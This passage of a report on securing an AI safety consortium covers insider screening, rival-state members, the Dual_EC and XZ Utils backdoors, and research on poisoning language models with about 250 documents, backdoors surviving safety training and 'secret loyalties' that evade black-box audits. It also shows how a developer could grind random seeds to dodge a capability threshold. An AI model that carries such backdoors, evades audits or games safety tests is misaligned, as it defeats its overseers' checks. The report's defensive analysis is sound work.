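| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 experts, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

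RAND lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including breaking into computers, bribing or blackmailing an employee, and getting a candidate hired. An employee who acts alone belongs in class 3, but one backed by a foreign intelligence service's money, software and patience is closer to class 4 or 5.

RAND thought that developers could make many improvements immediately, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access. It considered level 5 unachievable at the time and expected developers to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

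Since then, developers have said more about their security targets than about their results. Google's safety framework of February 2025 recommended level 2 for models that could seriously help with weapons or hacking, and level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard, ASL-3, but excluded sophisticated insiders and employees compromised by a state from its scope. No frontier developer appears to have published an outside audit that places it on RAND's scale. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, still cited RAND's findings as a reason to invest in security. She directs a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

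RAND's scale also fits a consortium's reports less well than it fits model weights. Toner puts the weights of a leading model at several terabytes. If a laboratory limits its servers to sending out 10 gigabytes a day, stealing 2 terabytes takes 200 days, and somebody may well notice. The same limit would not prevent the theft of a two-page jailbreak report. Toner points out that a valuable research secret may be a single sentence, which an employee can remember. A company that protects its weights very well may therefore still protect a consortium's reports poorly.

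### Whether the weakest member sets the level

Companies often describe a consortium as only as secure as its weakest member. Suppose six members hold the same report. Five of them each have a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, and the sixth has a 10% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99⁵ × 0.90 = 14.4%

The consortium is thus somewhat less secure than its weakest member, because the other five add risk. If those five halve their risk, the total risk falls only to 12.2%. If the weakest member cuts its risk to 1%, the total falls to 5.9%. The five strong members would do better to spend money on the weakest member's security than on their own, though most companies would be reluctant to justify that to their shareholders.

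The saying is more accurate for an infiltrator, who can pick the company with the loosest hiring checks, so further precautions at the other five make no difference.

But the argument assumes that every member holds the same material. A member's weights normally stay on its own systems, so a careless partner can't lose them. The consortium can also send reports to only some members. If the weak member in the example receives only the quarter of reports that concern its own products, the average risk per report falls from 14.4% to about 7.3%. The drawback is that this member would pay full fees for a quarter of the information.

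It is also hard to identify the weakest member, because the answer may depend on the kind of attack. A startup of 40 people who have known one another for years may be easy to hack but very hard to infiltrate. A company that has just hired thousands of engineers may have excellent firewalls but know little about many of its staff. One set of minimum security rules will suit neither, so a consortium should test members separately for each kind of attack before deciding what to share with them.

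### What screening would find

A natural response is to screen everyone. Take a company with 10,000 staff, and suppose that one person in 1,000 works for a foreign government. A screening programme catches 80% of real agents and wrongly flags 5% of honest employees. All three rates are invented. The share of flagged people who really are agents is

(0.001 × 0.80) / (0.001 × 0.80 + 0.999 × 0.05) = 1.6%

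The programme flags 8 of the company's 10 agents and misses 2, who now have a clean record. It also flags about 500 honest employees, or more than 60 for every agent it catches. Honest employees outnumber agents so heavily that even a small error rate among them produces far more false flags than real finds. If only one person in 10,000 is an agent, the share of flagged people who are agents drops to 0.16%.

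A second check on the 508 people would help if it were independent of the first. With the same error rates, it would flag about 6 agents and 25 innocent people, so roughly one in five of those flagged twice would be an agent. But the two checks together would miss 4 of the original 10 agents. Checks are also often not independent. If both use relatives in China as a warning sign, the second will mostly repeat the first one's mistakes.

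Selecting by nationality doesn't solve this either. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 employees come from a rival state and that half of the ten agents are among them. The rate in that group is one in 400, two and a half times the company's average. Even so, 399 of every 400 people in the group are innocent, and a programme that looked only at that group would miss the other five agents.

Screening can still be useful despite these figures, depending on what the company does with the people it flags. A flag is a good reason to check someone's access log but a very poor reason to accuse them. If a security officer spends a few hours comparing each flagged person's file access with their job, at $2,000 per person, the company pays about $1 million to find eight agents, and most of the innocent people never know they were checked. If the company suspends everyone flagged, it loses 5% of its honest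 staff.

The US government's China Initiative is the best available evidence of what happens when suspicion goes further. The Justice Department began it in 2018 to combat economic espionage, and the Biden administration ended it in 2022. The Wire China describes its cases against academics of Chinese origin as mostly failures. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 over allegedly concealed ties to China, and dropped the case a year later. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee after his first trial ended without a verdict. MIT Technology Review counted 148 defendants in 2021. Of these, 88% were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted or pleaded guilty.

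Those numbers aren't a false-alarm rate for company screening, because many of the academics were charged over paperwork rather than spying, some cases were still open, and a few defendants had fled. The Initiative also had successes, and the Justice Department counted the case against Xu Yanjun among them. But it also harmed people who were never charged. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) surveyed about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent in the United States and found that 72% didn't feel safe as researchers there and 61% had considered leaving the country. China supplies much of the world's top AI talent, so a laboratory that frightened away its Chinese employees could do itself more harm than a spy would, and those employees might join a Chinese competitor.

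Ding's case shows how hard it is to separate the two problems. He was guilty of theft, but in April 2025, while declining to dismiss the espionage charges, his judge said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought the case if another country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. In October 2026, two months after Ding was acquitted of espionage, the Wall Street Journal still wrote that a court had convicted him of giving Google's material "to China".

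Strict security can also silence people who have nothing to do with spying. On the day of Alfozan's arrest, OpenAI announced that it had fired three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. The researchers replied in a public letter that abrupt dismissals could discourage staff from raising safety concerns (*FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* (2026)). Outsiders can't judge who was right, but the dispute matters especially to a safety consortium, which depends on employees who are willing to report problems.

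Letting fewer people read shared reports is cheaper than screening everyone, and it reduces the risk without accusing anyone. If each of six members lets 30 people read the reports, and one person in 1,000 is an agent, the chance that at least one of the 180 readers is an agent is 16.5%. Screening everyone and removing all those flagged would cut it to about 4%. Allowing only five readers at each member would cut it to 3%. The consortium would still want to vet the remaining 30 readers, but it could do so carefully, give them a right to reply, and repeat the check every year or two. Repeat checks matter because the men at Twitter were, as far as anyone knows, honest employees when they were hired.

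### Open members from rival states

A Chinese laboratory that applies under its own name is easier to deal with than an agent, because everyone knows whom it answers to. A consortium can admit it, exclude it, or share only some of the material with it. Excluding Chinese laboratories is an easy decision for the exchange on distillation, because the American companies would otherwise be sending lists of suspicious accounts to the laboratories they accuse of running them. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) presents that exchange as a defence against Chinese industrial espionage.

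There are few precedents for admitting Chinese companies. The search company Baidu became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI in 2018. The Partnership is a non-profit through which companies, universities and campaign groups discuss good practice. Baidu left in 2020. The Partnership attributed this to the cost of membership at a difficult time for the company, although relations between China and the United States were also getting worse. No scandal seems to have come of Baidu's membership, but the Partnership mostly produced public guidance. There was little to steal, so the case doesn't show whether a Chinese member would keep a secret.

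Exclusion also has drawbacks, as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) found in 2019. The IEEE publishes research journals and develops technical standards. That May, the US government restricted exports to the Chinese company Huawei, and the IEEE told its editors to stop using Huawei employees as reviewers of unpublished papers. Chinese scientists protested, and at least one resigned from editorial boards. The IEEE let the reviewers return in early June, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. Nobody had accused the reviewers of misusing a paper. The lawyers' caution did lasting harm to the IEEE's claim to be an international body without making any paper safer.

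*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) examines the risks that joint work could advance harmful capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give one side an opening to harm the other. It finds two areas relatively promising: verification, meaning ways to check whether someone is keeping an agreement about AI, and shared protocols, such as common procedures for testing a model or responding to an incident. A verification method works only if both sides understand it, so secrecy would defeat its purpose. Joint evaluation of dangerous capabilities is harder, because a good test of whether a model can help with a pathogen also describes what such help looks like.

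Toner reaches a compatible conclusion, arguing that the information of most public interest, such as a model's test results, its intended behaviour and the developer's reasons for thinking it safe, overlaps very little with the trade secrets that thieves want. She is writing about disclosure to the public, governments and auditors, and would send findings about biological or nuclear weapons straight to the government. Her distinction is still useful for deciding what a member from a rival state could see.

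A simple rule is to assume that the member's government will read whatever the member receives. This may be unfair to the company, but it can't prove otherwise, and after the Log4j episode it would be taking a risk if it withheld a serious flaw from its government. The rule makes it fairly clear whether to share most kinds of material.

| Material | Share with an open member from a rival state? |
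|---|---|
| Testing procedures, incident terminology, verification methods | Yes |
| Jailbreaks that developers have fixed | Yes, and publish them |
| An unfixed jailbreak that affects the rival's own model | Usually, with only the detail it needs for a repair |
| An unfixed jailbreak that affects only other members | No |
| Attack reports that might concern its own government's hackers | No |
| Details of how a model helped with a weapon | No |

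The unfixed jailbreak in the third row is the difficult case. Telling the Chinese company about it protects the company's users and anyone criminals might attack with its model. But if the same jailbreak works on American models, the Chinese government may learn of it before the American developers fix it. The consortium could wait a few weeks for its other members to repair their models before telling the company, but waiting protects very little if criminals are already using the jailbreak.

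A Chinese company would likewise have to assume that American agencies could read its reports, so it might contribute only what it was about to publish anyway. That would be disappointing, but the consortium would at least have a named person to call when an AI agent from one country breaks into a computer in the other.

Tiering has limits. Members from a rival state will know that a more secret tier exists, and may resent it or try to get into it. Membership also lets their staff meet and recruit people from the other companies, and gives them a say in shared standards, where a hidden interest is harder to spot than a leak. The law may further restrict which tiers a consortium can offer. The US government has put the Chinese developer Z.AI, then known as Zhipu, on the same trade blacklist as Huawei. American export rules generally don't apply to published information, so a consortium may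 be able to share only that with a company on the list.

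## Covert influence on shared standards, code and data: cases and experiments

Someone who wants to weaken a shared test or a piece of shared code can do it by contributing to it. This is harder to detect than stealing a report, which leaves some trace in the access log, because the contributor is expected to open the files and most of their changes are improvements. Limiting access works well against spies but helps less here, because the contributor needs access to do work that everyone wants done. Expelling the contributor doesn't end the problem, as it would with a thief, because their work stays in use until someone has checked all of it.

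The two best-documented cases are Dual_EC_DRBG, in cryptography, and XZ Utils, in open-source software. A government agency proposed the suspect Dual_EC_DRBG design under its own name, while the XZ Utils contributor used a false name and is still unidentified.

### Dual_EC_DRBG: a flaw the committee knew about

A computer makes its secret encryption keys from a stream of numbers, and anyone who can predict the stream can read most of what the computer encrypts. In the early 2000s NIST and X9, a standards committee for the financial industry, were writing parallel standards for generating such numbers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications but also advises on protecting American ones, contributed a design called Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual_EC. X9 added it to its draft in 2003.

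Dual_EC uses two fixed public values, P and Q, which the NSA supplied. The design is believed to be secure if someone picks the values at random. But a person who picks them deliberately can keep a secret, called a trapdoor, that lets them predict the output.

While the standards were still being written, cryptographers pointed out in 2005 that the generator could contain a trapdoor. In 2006 they showed that its output was slightly biased, which should have disqualified it. Discarding more of each number would have removed the bias and made the trapdoor impractical to use, but the NSA said this was unnecessary and NIST accepted that.

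An outside expert review published by NIST (2014) explains why the design survived. NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves, the mathematics behind Dual_EC, and its overstretched staff concentrated on the parts of the standard they understood. The Defense Department was already using Dual_EC, and NIST thought a trapdoor unlikely. As a compromise, the standard described how to generate other values of P and Q, but it recommended the NSA's values, and products had to include those to pass NIST's validation. According to NIST's own account, *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015), nobody seems ever to have used the option of generating other values.

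Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist on the review panel, also blamed committees' tendency to compromise. He wrote that they will often accept a proposal with a single determined backer if it "seems harmless".

When the cryptographer Bruce Schneier publicised the possible trapdoor in Dual_EC in 2007, NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers. A NIST employee later told the panel that the agency had asked whether there was a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether a standard should include a design that could have one. NIST could have rejected Dual_EC on that ground without accusing the NSA of anything.

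In September 2013 newspapers reported that documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence its standards. Within days NIST advised everyone to stop using Dual_EC. By then it was in more than 50 cryptographic modules that NIST had validated, and the security company RSA had made it the default in one of its code libraries, according to Threatpost.

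There is still no public proof that the NSA built a trapdoor. Felten thought it "highly likely" that the agency had. Steve Lipner of Microsoft, who sat on the same panel, wrote that to his knowledge nobody had confirmed the allegations. The most suspicious fact is that the NSA resisted an easy fix that would have closed any trapdoor, but the Defense Department already used the design, which gave the NSA an innocent reason to resist changes.

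A planted weakness can also benefit someone other than the person who planted it. In December 2015 the equipment maker Juniper disclosed unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers found that an intruder had changed the constant Q in Juniper's version of Dual_EC.

### What NIST changed

NIST removed Dual_EC from its draft standard in April 2014. It also promised to publish every comment on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law forbids it. NIST (2015) lists further changes, including better records, training on conflicts of interest, an extra $6 million for cryptographic work, and a right of appeal. Critics can appeal only on the grounds that NIST didn't follow its process, not that a standard is technically weak. NSA staff who help write a standard now appear as authors, whereas NIST previously sometimes mentioned them only in the acknowledgements.

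Kelsey said the changes might help prevent another Dual_EC but "mostly they're not enough". He put more faith in independent expertise and a more sceptical culture.

NIST couldn't ignore the NSA, because the law required the two to consult and the NSA's advice had often been good. In the 1970s, the NSA helped NIST's predecessor with the Data Encryption Standard and suggested changes to the standard's internal tables without explaining them. Many people suspected sabotage. Years later, academic researchers discovered a method of attack that the altered tables resisted. But the NSA had also argued for a shorter key, which did weaken the standard. Outsiders at the time had no good way to tell the helpful advice from the harmful advice, because the same experts gave both without reasons.

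### XZ Utils: two years of useful work

XZ Utils is a free program for compressing files. Nearly 30,000 software packages in two popular versions of Linux used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). One man, Lasse Collin, maintained it as an unpaid hobby.

Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how Lasse Collin, the maintainer of xz, lost control of the project. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent a small, harmless improvement, then others. In April 2022 "Jigar Kumar" began complaining on the project's mailing list that Tan's work was waiting too long for approval, and later wrote that nothing would progress without a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems. "Dennis Ens" said he was sorry to hear it and suggested that Collin hand over part of the project. The email addresses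 behind these complaints seem to have appeared nowhere else online, so the identities were probably fake. By the end of June, Collin was describing Tan as practically a co-maintainer.

By December 2022 Tan could add code directly. The Intercept (2024) notes that a co-maintainer needed nobody's approval. In March 2023 Tan published a release for the first time and redirected reports from an automated bug-finding service to an address Tan controlled. In January 2024 Tan moved the project's website to a service Tan could access. Each step would have been normal for a volunteer taking over from a tired colleague.

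In February 2024 Tan published a version with a hidden backdoor that would have let someone with the right key run commands on many Linux servers without logging in. Tan and at least one other suspicious account then urged Linux distributors to adopt the new version.

Andres Freund, a software developer who didn't consider himself a security researcher, found the backdoor because his test computer had become slow. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reports that a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He had also noticed odd errors from a debugging tool, and traced both problems to XZ. He published a warning on 29 March, 34 days after the first compromised release. The compromised versions had reached mostly test editions of Linux, and btw.media, a trade site, found no public record of widespread successful attacks.

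If the backdoor had been faster, Freund might not have investigated. In late February, another developer had proposed a routine clean-up of related software that would have made the backdoor useless, and some analysts think this rushed the attacker into making mistakes.

Nobody has publicly identified Tan. *XZ Utils Backdoor*, on Schneier on Security, attributes the operation to a state because of its patience and skill, but this is an expert's opinion, not proof. A criminal group, or a company that sells ways into computers, could also wait two years for access to so many servers. One programmer looked for further clues in the times at which Tan saved changes, then found a mistake in his analysis using a script from Bachmeyer (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*. Clocks and time zones are also easy to fake.

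Tan may have been hard to spot earlier. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) reports no known malicious content in Tan's first contributions. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) describes how Tan expanded into reviewing, community management and infrastructure, and concludes that this pattern is hard to distinguish from that of an enthusiastic, honest contributor.

Collin and NIST had very different resources, but both were short of time and accepted help from someone who had plenty to offer. A consortium of large companies can afford full-time maintainers, but its engineers may have main jobs elsewhere, and then the dull upkeep of shared code will probably fall to whoever volunteers.

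### How few documents can corrupt a model

A contributor can also influence an AI model through its training data, without changing any code. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. If that were true, the largest models would be protected, because 0.1% of their training data is too much for anyone to plant easily.

Researchers mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). Thirty-six of the models got about 20 tokens, or word fragments, of text per parameter, so the larger ones trained on far more clean text. The other 36, all in the two smallest sizes, got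 half or double that amount. The researchers then mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If an attacker had needed to control 0.1% of the training text, as previously assumed, attacking the largest model would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length, roughly 600 times as many.

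Frontier models have far more than 13 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for them. Gibberish is also easy to teach, and a subtler behaviour might need more examples. In a separate test, the researchers trained an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. But *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reviews other experiments, which found that some backdoors survived safety training and that training against bad behaviour can hide a backdoor instead of removing it.

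Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers teach a model to be helpful and refuse dangerous requests. They used Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The poisoned examples taught the model to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger phrase. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. The Llama model still refused harmful requests without the phrase, so it would have passed an ordinary safety test.

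The fine-tuning result is more relevant to a consortium, because a contributor to a shared set of safety examples can reach several rival developers at once through data those developers have reason to trust. Anyone can post text on the public web, but they have to hope that a developer collects it.

Spot checks work poorly when there are so few bad examples. If a shared set of 100,000 contains 250 bad examples, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has a 92% chance of seeing at least one. If the set grows to a million with the same 250 bad examples, the chance drops to 22%. In both cases, the reviewer also has to recognise the example as bad.

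### From trigger phrases to secret loyalties

A trigger phrase is a fairly crude way to make a model serve an attacker. Banerjee and Aarne describe two other ways. One is a general political slant, which they consider the least worrying because standard tests can find it. The other is a "secret loyalty", in which the model works towards the attacker's goals in many situations without a trigger. Their 2026 report is a policy analysis, not an experiment, and they judge that current models lack the awareness and independence to act on such a loyalty.

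In May 2026, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* tested a more limited version, using models built to have narrow secret loyalties. These models could escape audits that examine only a model's answers. The result doesn't contradict Banerjee and Aarne, since a narrow loyalty requires less of a model than open-ended scheming, and it doesn't show that any company's model has such a loyalty. But a consortium that lets members audit one another only by questioning each other's models would be relying on the type of test that failed.

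### What could go wrong with a consortium's shared work

There is no confirmed case of anyone secretly weakening an AI consortium's tests or tools. The opportunities are easy to describe, however.

| Shared material | Possible harm | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Leaves out the questions on which one model is most dangerous | Someone had to choose the questions |
| Safety filter | Misses the same kind of request at every member | No filter catches everything |
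| Evaluation code | Counts an interrupted answer as a refusal | An ordinary bug |
| Risk threshold | Sits just above one company's latest score | Experts disagree about where danger begins |

A gap in the filter could do the most immediate damage, because every company that installed the filter would have it. A slanted threshold might last longer, because people can't show that it is wrong by running it, as they can with code. A threshold rests on judgement, so a member can defend a bad one for years without saying anything false.

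Whoever supplies a supposedly random number can influence what is built from it. The NSA also supplied the starting numbers for 15 elliptic curves that NIST recommended. Felten found no evidence of a trapdoor in the curves, but pointed out that a party with secret knowledge of weak curves could try a million starting numbers and submit one that produced a weak curve.

The same trick would work on a safety test. Suppose a company's model can answer 80% of a pool of 10,000 dangerous questions, and a score of 75% or more triggers extra safeguards. The consortium will test the model on 500 questions drawn at random, and the company supplies the starting number for the draw. If the company secretly tries 1,000 starting numbers and submits the one that gives the lowest score, the model will typically score about 74% and avoid the safeguards. Anyone who repeats the draw with that starting number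 will get the same questions and see nothing wrong.

Felten's remedy was to choose the curves through a public, demonstrably random procedure. Consortium members could each submit a sealed number, open all the numbers together and use their sum to seed the draw. The result would be unpredictable as long as one member was honest.

### Steering a standard towards a product

Most people who try to skew a standard have a commercial motive. A company may push for a format its product already uses or a method it has patented. Patents also distort choices when nobody cheats. According to NIST's review, the agency chose one encryption method largely because patents complicated the alternatives, which were probably more robust. Kelsey said that standards bodies were much more familiar with pressure over intellectual property than with attempts to weaken a standard so that someone could exploit it.

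One useful clue is whether the advantage would last if everyone knew about it. A patent still earns money when it is public, and a company can argue openly that its format is the best, but a trapdoor loses most of its value once people know it exists. A member that resists an easy fix without giving a reason therefore deserves more suspicion than one that admits the fix would take it six months of work.

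Even so, this clue rarely settles the matter. Suppose that 95 of every 100 slanted proposals are commercial and 5 come from states, and that a member refuses a harmless fix without explanation in 10% of the commercial cases and 80% of the state ones. Among the members that refuse, the share acting for a state is

(5 × 0.80) / (5 × 0.80 + 95 × 0.10) = 30%

With these invented figures, a commercial motive is still the more likely explanation. The categories also overlap, since a state-backed company may want both sales and secret access.

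The consortium can usually judge a proposal without establishing why a member made it. For example, the other members can reject a threshold that has no published justification, or a set of test questions that only one company can check. They need evidence of motive only when they consider expelling the member or calling the police.

### Which defences have evidence behind them

**Recorded authorship.** The XZ project's history already listed Tan's changes under Tan's name. This didn't prevent the attack, but it helped afterwards. According to his site Tukaani, Collin reviewed the history and released clean versions two months after the discovery. Records of who contributed what would help in the same way with poisoned data. If a reviewer finds one bad example and knows which member sent it, the consortium can start with that member's 2,000 contributions instead of examining all 100,000.

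A recorded name is useful only if it belongs to a real person. A consortium can meet its contributors, which Collin never could with Tan, but a meeting wouldn't expose a real employee who secretly works for someone else. Software might eventually help spot suspicious contributors. *Beneath the Mask* (2025) investigates whether contribution records can reveal malicious identities, and notes that nobody had previously tried to search other projects automatically for behaviour like Tan's.

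The evidence for independent reproduction is more direct. The package that Tan published contained a file that was missing from the project's public code, and without that file the backdoor stayed inactive. Anyone who had built the program from the public code, or compared that code with the package, could have noticed the difference. Tan's valid digital signature on the package proved only that Tan had approved the contents. The comparison isn't automatic, because legitimate packages also contain extra generated files, and somebody has to explain each one.

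A second consortium member could rebuild the evaluation code and run it on a model whose results are already known. This would catch altered software and many scoring mistakes. It wouldn't catch a biased set of questions, because they would give the same biased score every time. Retraining a frontier model to check its data would be expensive.

Tan could add code alone, so requiring a second person to approve every change would at least have made the attack harder. *Human-Certified Module Repositories* proposes this rule, along with public records of who signed each release, but does not report a trial. Someone also needs the power to act on what reviewers find. Outside cryptographers discovered both problems with Dual_EC before the final X9 standard was published, but the standard still included the NSA's design.

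Reviewers must also be independent. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing a hidden flaw, the chance that at least one of three will notice it is 66% if they work separately, but stays near 30% if they all rely on the same expert's explanation. In the XZ case, a second suspicious account, "Hans Jansen", supplied a change that the backdoor later used. A reviewer should therefore come from a different member company than the author, preferably one with a competing interest. *Closing the Chain* (2025) counts 35 attack techniques in the XZ case, so relying on review alone would be unwise.

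Freund could investigate XZ because the code was public. Outsiders can't inspect a confidential filter or a secret set of test questions, so the consortium has to pay people to look for faults that a curious stranger might otherwise have found. If it can publish the evaluation code and keep only the questions secret, it still gets some outside scrutiny for free.

**Disclosed funding.** The evidence is weakest for this defence. Nobody has measured whether disclosure prevents covert influence, and the committee knew about the NSA's role in Dual_EC. But disclosure might have helped RSA's customers. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual_EC the default in RSA's library. RSA denied that it had knowingly adopted a flawed design. Customers who had known about a payment would have had a reason to ask why RSA preferred a slow generator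 that cryptographers already distrusted.

Disclosure works best against ordinary commercial influence, because a legitimate company risks its reputation if it hides a patent or a paying customer. A government's front company would lie on the disclosure form, but the form would still let the other members expel the company for a false declaration without proving that it was spying.

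## Security practice and technical trials for sharing with limited trust

A consortium can expel a member for making a false declaration, but by then that member may have read two years of reports. Other methods limit what a member can take or misuse while the others still trust it. The simplest are rules about who may read a document, and the most elaborate let companies compare secrets without revealing them to one another.

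### Labels, small groups and deletion dates

Security teams commonly use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that a sender puts on a document to show how widely recipients may share it. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains the definitions. The examples in the last column are suggestions, not part of the protocol.

| Label | Who may read the document | AI safety material it might suit |
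|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it | How a model helped with a step towards a weapon |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | An unfixed jailbreak |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need to know | Signs of an attack that customers must look for |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider security community, but not the public | A fixed jailbreak, shortly before publication |
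| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A testing method |

The labels cost almost nothing and work well against carelessness, because an employee can see at a glance whether she may forward a document. The difference between the two amber labels matters for AI companies because only one allows sharing with clients, who may include thousands of businesses. But a label carries no penalty, so it won't stop a spy. It also covers only who may read a document, so a consortium needs a separate rule on how the document may be used, such as the Frontier Model Forum's list of permitted uses.

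The closest public equivalent for AI safety material comes from METR, a non-profit that tests models for several competing developers. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels, from public to siloed. Staff start the names of documents and chat channels with the level, and software stops them from sharing a document outside METR unless they have explicitly marked it for external sharing.

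Need-to-know groups limit the number of readers, which protects against both leaks and infiltrators. A "clean team" also limits what those readers pass on. Companies that plan to merge use such teams so that sales staff don't see the other company's prices before the deal closes. People with no role in sales read both companies' figures and pass on only totals. Similarly, a laboratory's clean team could read a jailbreak report, write several thousand training examples, and give them to the engineers who train the main product. The engineers wouldn't learn which competitor had the weakness or how it was found.

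A clean team is mainly a defence against rivals, though it would also help with competition law. It needs skilled engineers who then can't work on the product for a while, and a large company can spare three such people more easily than a startup can. No frontier developer seems to have described a clean team for consortium reports.

Access logs help investigators after a leak and may deter insiders. METR sends the logs from most of its platforms to software that looks for signs of stolen accounts or unauthorised access, and an alert that stays unresolved for 12 hours is escalated. METR (2026) disclosed that a thief nonetheless used one of its keys to public models for three weeks in 2026. If a consortium sends each report as a file, every member keeps its own log and would have to hand it over in an investigation. If members can only view reports on a shared server, one log covers everyone,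 but the server becomes the best target for an attacker.

Deletion dates limit how much a thief can find. A member that receives 20 reports a month will hold 720 after three years, but only about 60 if it deletes each one after 90 days. Nobody can easily prove that a competitor has deleted every copy. Lawyers may also want to keep evidence of how the company responded to a warning, so the company can delete the report and keep a short record of the date and the repair.

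Deletion can also protect a tester from a developer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) mentions "zero-data retention" for some outside testers, which normally means the company doesn't store what they ask its models. This keeps secret test questions out of the developer's files.

### Marking copies to trace a leak

A consortium can make leaks easier to trace by giving each member a slightly different copy of a report. Choosing between two equivalent words in three places produces 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, enough for the Forum's six members.

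| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | found | several | quickly |
| B | found | several | rapidly |
| C | found | some | quickly |
| D | found | some | rapidly |
| E | observed | several | quickly |
| F | observed | several | rapidly |

If the copy with "observed", "several" and "quickly" appears on a criminal website, it came from E. But suppose A and D compare their copies before leaking the document. They see that the second and third word choices differ, so they know those words are marks. They take "several" from A's copy and "rapidly" from D's, and publish a version with "found", "several" and "rapidly". This version matches B's copy, so the consortium accuses B, which is innocent.

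Six word choices would prevent this kind of framing. The consortium would use the ordinary word everywhere except in one place, which is different for each member. If A and D mix their copies, they can't produce the unusual word that marks B, because neither copy contains it. They can still remove both of their own marks and publish a version that identifies nobody.

Gábor Tardos (2003), a Hungarian mathematician, showed how to catch at least one of the colluders with high probability. His scheme hands out the versions at random, with one version much rarer than the other in many places. When a copy leaks, the consortium compares it with each member's copy and gives every member a score. A match on a rare version counts for more. At every marked place, the colluders have to use a version that at least one of them received, so over many places at least one of them matches the leak more often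 than chance would explain. The number of places it takes is

100 × c² × ln(n / ε)

with the logarithm rounded up to a whole number. Here c is the number of colluders, n the number of members, and ε (epsilon) the acceptable chance of accusing an innocent one. For six members and a 1% chance of a false accusation, ln(600) is about 6.4, which rounds up to 7. Catching two colluders therefore takes 100 × 4 × 7 = 2,800 places. Catching three takes 6,300.

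A two-page jailbreak report contains perhaps 30 places where an editor could change a word without changing the meaning. Later mathematicians greatly reduced the constant of 100, but even with a constant of 5, tracing two colluders would require 140 places. A shared set of 100,000 test conversations has plenty of room, because the consortium only has to change one harmless phrase in each of 2,800 conversations. To also trace a thief who leaks a tenth of the set, it can mark 28,000.

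The colluders can also defeat the marks by rewriting the whole text. An AI model can paraphrase a memo in seconds, which removes every mark that depends on wording. Marks in a dataset are harder, but not impossible, to remove, because rewriting 100,000 conversations takes more work and may spoil some of them as test questions.

Marking requires few resources from the consortium, but it works only if the stolen material turns up somewhere. It is therefore useful against careless members and insiders who publish. It does not work against an intelligence service or a rival that quietly applies what it learned, because neither shows its copy to anyone.

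AI developers have used a simpler kind of mark to keep tests out of training data. The files of BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, contain a unique string of characters that developers can use to recognise them. The string identifies the dataset but cannot show who leaked it. OpenAI still found that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, and left the BIG-bench results out of its report. There seems to be no public case of an AI consortium giving its members individually marked copies.

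### Comparing lists of suspicious accounts

Two laboratories that suspect the same people of distilling their models would benefit from comparing account details. But neither wants to give a competitor its customers' details, and some of the suspects are innocent. Private set intersection lets the laboratories compare their lists while revealing only the entries that appear on both.

Exchanging hashes, a common first idea, fails to protect data when there are few possible inputs. A hash function turns any text into a fixed string of characters, and nobody can run it backwards, but a competitor can hash every possible input and look up each hash it receives in the resulting table. The older and still widely used type of internet address has about 4.3 billion possible values, and a single graphics card can hash them all in seconds. Phone numbers have the same weakness, as do email addresses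 that have appeared in earlier data leaks. Adding a secret word to every entry before hashing doesn't help, because both laboratories have to know the word for their hashes to match.

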